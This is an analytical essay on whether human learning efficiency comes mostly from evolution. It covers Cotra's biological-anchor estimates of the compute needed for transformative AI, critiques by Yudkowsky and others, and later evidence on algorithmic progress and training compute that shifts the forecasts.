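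Two readers of Patel's essay questioned the use of loss. One pointed out that people would do much worse than language models at predicting the next token, so the model and the person aren't compared at the same level of performance. This is a fair criticism of the headline ratio, because a model trained on trillions of tokens knows far more than any one person, and only part of its data contributed to abilities that the person also has. The other reader suggested that abilities may improve suddenly once loss falls below some threshold, so a small reduction in loss could make a model a much faster learner. The appearance of in-context learning after a few billion tokens is a precedent, but nobody has found a similar jump that depends on size alone.

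Byrnes admitted that thinking of the brain as a 100-trillion-parameter language model is coherent, but he doesn't believe it. Brains keep learning throughout life, plan with a model of the world and, in his view, never learn by pure imitation, and the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a transformer. Sutton's plans also don't rely on size. According to Sequoia Capital, he and Javed aim to build a mind that runs on 20 watts, never stops learning and has a trillion parameters, a hundredth of the number of synapses in the brain.

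On present evidence, size probably explains about one order of magnitude of the data gap, which spans nearly five or more. The Chinchilla formula can't prove this, but the only direct evidence at a child's scale also supports it.

### What would change their minds

An extension of the experiments by Kim and colleagues could settle much of the argument about size. Researchers would train larger and larger models on the same 200 million tokens of text, tuning the training method for each model. If the saving in data passed 100-fold and kept growing, Patel would have to give up his claim that scaling can't close the gap. If it levelled off below tenfold, Knoche would lose only one of his explanations.

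If Patel is right about new skills, companies will keep needing hundreds of experts for each one. He would have to abandon his argument if a pretrained model could learn an unfamiliar job from the manual and a few weeks of ordinary correction, and still do the job months later. If better models kept needing as much specialized data for every new skill, Amodei's expectation of broad generalization would look wrong, and so would Buckman's view that in-context learning already serves the role of human learning.

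Byrnes's imagined driving test would decide between him and Knoche if someone ran it with no limit on computing power. If a program built from known methods learned to drive after 18 virtual years and 30 real hours, it would refute Byrnes's claim that brains can do something no existing algorithm can. Repeated failure, despite plenty of memory and computation, would suggest that Knoche's list of familiar remedies leaves out something important. If a small program succeeded with little computation, Knoche would be wrong to expect that better sample efficiency usually requires more computation.

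Sutskever's distinction between old and new skills suggests a test of what people inherit. Researchers could invent a formal system unlike anything in human history or the models' training data, then teach it to adults and pretrained models using the same examples and feedback. If people's advantage over the models were as large as it is in driving, a general method of learning would be the better explanation. If the advantage nearly disappeared, much of people's advantage in driving probably comes from priors about space, objects and movement.

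## What the answer changes in AI forecasts

For each answer, Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, if researchers had two to five years to design it. She then turned these amounts into dates. Her estimates range from the computation of one human lifetime to the 10^41 FLOP of evolution, but most of her forecast rests on estimates between the two, which also depend on what people inherit.

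### One lifetime of computation

Cotra assumed that the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s and that an intelligent person reaches peak productivity after about 32 years, or 10^9 seconds:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^24 FLOP

The brain's rate of computation is by far the less certain of the two inputs. Carlsmith collected estimates from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which give lifetime totals of 10^21 to 7 × 10^30 FLOP. The lower total is a hundredth of AlphaStar's training compute, and the upper one is 70,000 times that of a 10^26 FLOP training run.

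She then raised the anchor about a thousandfold, to a median of 10^27 FLOP, and called the size of the adjustment somewhat arbitrary. Her first reason was that existing programs already needed far more experience than a person gets. By her count, GPT-3 had trained on about 100 lifetimes of reading and AlphaStar on 10,000 lifetimes of play. She also expected a transformative model to perform about ten times as much computation per second as the brain. A larger model needs more data too, so a tenfold increase in size raises the training compute roughly a hundredfold. Finally, Paul Christiano had found that human inventions typically cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make as their natural counterparts, and Cotra thought training a model was more like making an invention than running one.

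Inborn priors were another reason for the adjustment. Babies might start with some grasp of faces, grammar, physics or the edges of objects. Researchers would have to find out by trial and error how to build these into a model, or use extra computation to make up for their absence. Cotra expected this to take only "somewhat more computation", so evolution's contribution is only one part of a thousandfold adjustment. Anyone who thinks evolution did most of the training would consider that far too little.

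Cotra gave this anchor a weight of only 5%. AlphaStar had cost about $1 million to train, and many companies could have spent hundreds of times as much. If that were enough to train a transformative model, she would expect one of them to have done so already, or at least to be earning far more from AI. She therefore ruled out anything below 10^23 FLOP and lowered the probability of amounts up to 10^27, which raised the anchor's median to 10^28.

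That is a good argument about the methods of 2020, but it doesn't establish a minimum for the computation a better method might need. A brain needs only one lifetime's worth, although it starts with an evolved design that engineers didn't have.

### Training episodes as long as a generation

Cotra thought that a model could transform the economy by itself only if it learned new skills about as efficiently as a person. Gradient descent had been used for decades without a dramatic improvement in sample efficiency, and she doubted that researchers could design a learning algorithm with roughly human efficiency by hand. They would more likely have to search for one by meta-learning, as she guessed natural selection had done for people.

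Such a search could be very expensive, because it takes time to find out which of two learners is better. Selection compared animals over whole generations, which probably lasted months or years for most of the relevant period. Cotra called the experience needed for one such comparison the effective horizon length. She measured it in subjective time, the time a person would take to have the same experience. The cost of training is then

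FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per episode × number of episodes

For a network somewhat like the brain, she assumed 10^16 FLOP per subjective second and about 3 × 10^14 parameters. Her estimate of training compute then depended on the horizon, which is how long a learner has to be observed before anyone can judge it. The median was 10^31 FLOP for a horizon of about half a minute, 3 × 10^34 for nine hours and 10^38 for a year, a range of seven orders of magnitude.

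Evolution could not shorten this wait, but engineers might be able to. They can reward a step that usually leads to a good result later, as adults praise children for brushing their teeth. A model can imitate experts or build a long decision from short pieces of reasoning. Skills practised on short problems may also carry over to long ones.

Cotra's genome anchor keeps the long episodes but assumes far fewer parameters. Selection searched among compact genomes rather than all possible large brains, so perhaps researchers could do the same. She allowed one parameter for each of the genome's 7.5 × 10^8 bytes and used a horizon of about five years. Her median estimate was 3 × 10^33 FLOP, which implies roughly two episodes per parameter. Counting only the 10 megabytes estimated earlier for the brain lowers the total to 10^32 FLOP or a little less.

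This anchor is the closest of hers to the view that people inherit a compact method of learning. She doubted that researchers could soon build such a model, because each parameter would have to control millions of operations per step, compared with 1 to 100 in ordinary networks. She found the anchor more useful as a hint about how much of a model's training would need long episodes.

Her main evidence against it was a calculation about video games. She supposed that a program smaller than a mouse's brain could learn to pick up a new game in an hour. Training an ordinary network to do this would have cost about $200 million, so it was no surprise that nobody had. But a mouse's genome is about the same size as a human's, and she estimated that training a program with that few parameters would cost only $2.25 million, so somebody should have done it by then. The comparison is uneven because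 she assumed one episode per parameter for the cheap version and, in effect, about 20 for the expensive one. The formula she used for the ordinary network would put the cheap version at about $75 million, which makes the absence of such a program much weaker evidence.

Later results also count against some of Cotra's reasons for expecting long episodes. EfficientZero V2 has a hand-designed learning method, yet it learns many Atari games about as quickly as people do, though not games where rewards are rare. Language models developed in-context learning by predicting one token at a time, which is about the shortest horizon possible. Cotra knew that GPT-3 could learn in context, but thought it succeeded only on tasks that take a person less than a minute.

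### What the weights are worth in years

To turn these amounts into dates, a forecaster needs the growth rate of effective compute, which is the computation available for a training run multiplied by improvements in how efficiently methods use it. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's assumptions implied growth of 3.6 times a year, whereas the actual rate was 10.7 times. At a constant rate g, the time needed to get from one amount to another is

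years = log₁₀(ratio of the amounts) ÷ log₁₀(g)

An order of magnitude therefore takes 1.8 years at the slower rate and just under one year at the faster rate. The table gives Cotra's weights and shows how far the date would move, relative to the medium horizon, if all the weight went to one hypothesis. She considered the medium horizon most likely, and it lies near the middle of her distribution.

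| Hypothesis | Median FLOP | Weight | Change at 3.6× a year | Change at 10.7× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 12 years earlier | 6 years earlier |
| Network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% | 6 years earlier | 3 years earlier |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 2 years earlier | 1 year earlier |
| Network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | – | – |
| Network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% | 6 years later | 3 years later |
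| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 12 years later | 6 years later |
| More than any of these | – | 10% | – | – |

Without Cotra's adjustments, the lifetime figure of 10^24 would bring the date forward by 19 years at the slower rate, or 10 at the faster. The 17 orders of magnitude between that figure and the evolution anchor would take 31 years to cover at the slower rate and 17 at the faster. Assuming a constant rate makes the higher anchors look closer than they are, because companies can't keep multiplying their spending for decades.

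Astral Codex Ten observes that using only the human brain anchor with a medium horizon (hours to days) would hardly change the forecast. This is because the lifetime and evolution anchors lie almost equally far on either side of it and together have only 15% of the weight, as the table shows. The dispute over evolution affected Cotra's forecast much more through the horizon length, which distinguishes the hypotheses that together have 65% of the weight.

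### Whether biology limits the machine

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) rejects the whole method. He begins with an imagined argument with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated the brain's rate at 10^13 operations per second and extrapolated when computers would match it. Yudkowsky replies that when AGI arrives depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how quickly people learn about cognition and algorithms, and how much computing power a mind requires at a given level of that knowledge. He argues that only the first follows a curve that anyone can extrapolate, and that almost nothing is known about the third.

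Yudkowsky was confident that a skilled designer could match the brain with less computation. Few neurons fire more than 200 times a second, so a brain can carry out only about 100 steps in a row when it recognizes something quickly. It compensates by performing an enormous number of operations at once. A chip can perform billions of steps in a row and can imitate parallel work by doing the pieces one after another, but many tasks that need a long sequence of steps can't be done in parallel. Yudkowsky also thought general intelligence had evolved too recently for selection to have made it efficient.

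If this is right, neither 10^24 nor 10^41 FLOP measures how much compute a different kind of design would need. A brain uses 10^24 FLOP once it has inherited its design, and a particular search used 10^41 FLOP to find that design.

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Cotra worked, replied that the anchors were useful for bounding the date, not for pinpointing it. A more efficient design would make AI arrive sooner than the anchors suggest, but they can still be used to argue that it probably won't arrive much later. This answers Yudkowsky's point about efficiency but leaves open whether the bounds are sound.

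In a comment on the essay, Vanessa Kosoy described one way to justify them. If researchers always quickly find the best algorithm for the computers they have, they should match biology by the time they have as much computation as it used, and sooner if biology's algorithm was poor. This reasoning could support the lifetime and evolution anchors, but not the estimates for brain-sized networks, because networks built with the methods of 2020 might stop improving long before they reached that size.

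The lifetime figure has already failed as a bound of this kind. A training run of 10^26 FLOP uses a hundred times Cotra's 10^24, but the resulting models still don't accumulate skills over months as a person does. Either the brain performs far more than 10^15 FLOP/s, or researchers haven't found a learning method as good as the one people inherit. Someone who credits evolution with the method would expect the second explanation, but it doesn't establish how much computation researchers will need to find their own.

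Yudkowsky's critics also defended the emphasis on computing power. Carl Shulman pointed out that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude while the number of researchers had grown by only a few, and that more computing power also helps researchers find better methods. Christiano described a comparison of chess programs that shows how hard it is to separate the effects of hardware and software. Modern software could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computation, while modern hardware would have made the winner's computation far more than 1,000 times cheaper. Hardware looks more important by that measure, but software looks more important by another, because no realistic amount of computation would have brought the 1995 software up to the standard of 2015.

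Moravec's record is also better than Yudkowsky's essay suggests. Yudkowsky writes that Moravec predicted strong AI around 2010. Daniel Kokotajlo checked Moravec's 1988 book and found a prediction that personal computers would have human-equivalent computing power in 40 years, which means 2028.

### Where the forecast went wrong

Cotra's forecast centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective finds that she was nearly right about spending and the price of computation, and that her main error was about algorithmic progress. She had assumed that better methods would make training about 30% more efficient each year, but they made it about three times as efficient each year. Over six years, that compounds to a 730-fold gain instead of a 5-fold one.

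Cotra's main source found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers couldn't test improvements on it directly and might have to solve several separate problems. Later research found much faster progress on difficult tasks than on easy ones. As in the chess comparison, the value of a better method depends on the level of performance one wants to reach.

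If effective compute started at 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and grew by a factor of 3.6 a year, it would reach the medium-horizon figure in 2041. With growth by a factor of 10.7 a year, it would reach that figure in 2031. Correcting the growth rate therefore brings the date forward by ten years, nearly as much as putting all the weight on the lifetime anchor would at the slower rate. John Crox made a similar correction to a 2023 extension of Cotra's model and got 2030. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the forecast.

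The true rate may be higher still. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a 2026 commentary on an investigation of Anthropic by the evaluator METR, reports that capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the speedup to AI doing AI research. If effective compute also began growing about twice as fast, the full gap between one lifetime and all of evolution would amount to only about eight years of growth.

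Astral Codex Ten is less convincing on horizons. It rules out the shortest one because AI systems could already do most tasks that take people seconds and were approaching tasks that take a day. But Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience needed for one piece of feedback during training, and a model trained with short horizons may still be able to do long tasks. Models that learned mostly by predicting the next token can now do hours of work, which if anything supports her hope that short-horizon skills carry over to longer tasks. The support is only partial, because companies also use reinforcement learning on longer tasks.

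Epoch AI criticized the model more broadly for having many free variables and therefore giving a very wide range of training requirements. That range fairly reflects how little anyone knew. The greater weakness was that Cotra assigned too little uncertainty to the growth rate. According to Astral Codex Ten, her forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those now typically predicted.

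### What a model inherits from text

The most recent evidence comes from Anthropic. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov notes that Anthropic's largest models could have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models. But even 10^27 FLOP would be a hundred-trillionth of the evolution anchor.

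OpenAI's models followed a similar course. GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, although the earlier trend would have required about 10^27 FLOP. Part of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, reports four OpenAI models' scores on Anthropic's version of a combined capability index. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had nearly the same pretraining loss, about 0.90, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 predicted text better, with a loss of 0.876, but scored 137, below o1 and o3.

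These results make it very unlikely that engineers need anything like 10^41 FLOP to build highly capable AI. They don't show that such abilities could have developed from nothing with 10^26 FLOP, because the models learn from text written by people with evolved brains and years of learning. The text gives a model concepts, methods of reasoning and the results of people's experiments. In the toy example, this would be like receiving both the winning setting and many of the final program's answers.

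A rough calculation shows how much computation this can leave out. A good typist writes about one word a second. At that speed, 4 × 10^13 tokens of text represent 4 × 10^13 seconds of human work. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the writers' brains performed

4 × 10^13 s × 10^15 FLOP/s = 4 × 10^28 FLOP

while they typed, 400 times as much as a training run of 10^26 FLOP. If the text had 100 million authors, their lifetimes up to age 32 would add another 10^32 FLOP, before counting any of the evolution behind them. Most of that computation went into things other than producing useful text, so these totals don't measure what the text is worth to a model. They do show that a model's own training is a small part of the computation that preceded its abilities.

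Whether human learning is mostly inherited hardly matters to forecasts about abilities already captured in text, since a company can train on the text without repeating the evolution of the people who wrote it. It matters more for abilities that people can't easily write down. A textbook can describe what a programmer knows, but it doesn't contain the process by which the programmer's brain learns from a mistake and remembers the lesson for years. If AI needs that process too, researchers will have to design it or find it by search, and nobody yet knows how much compute the search would take.

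Cotra expected efficient learning to be necessary for an automated scientist. METR's findings suggest that models can speed up AI research considerably without first matching people at lasting learning. But Cotra's definition of transformative AI requires a tenfold rise in economic growth, which hasn't happened. Forecasters would now do better to ask whether text, reinforcement learning and in-context learning are enough to produce that rise than to estimate how much computation evolution used.
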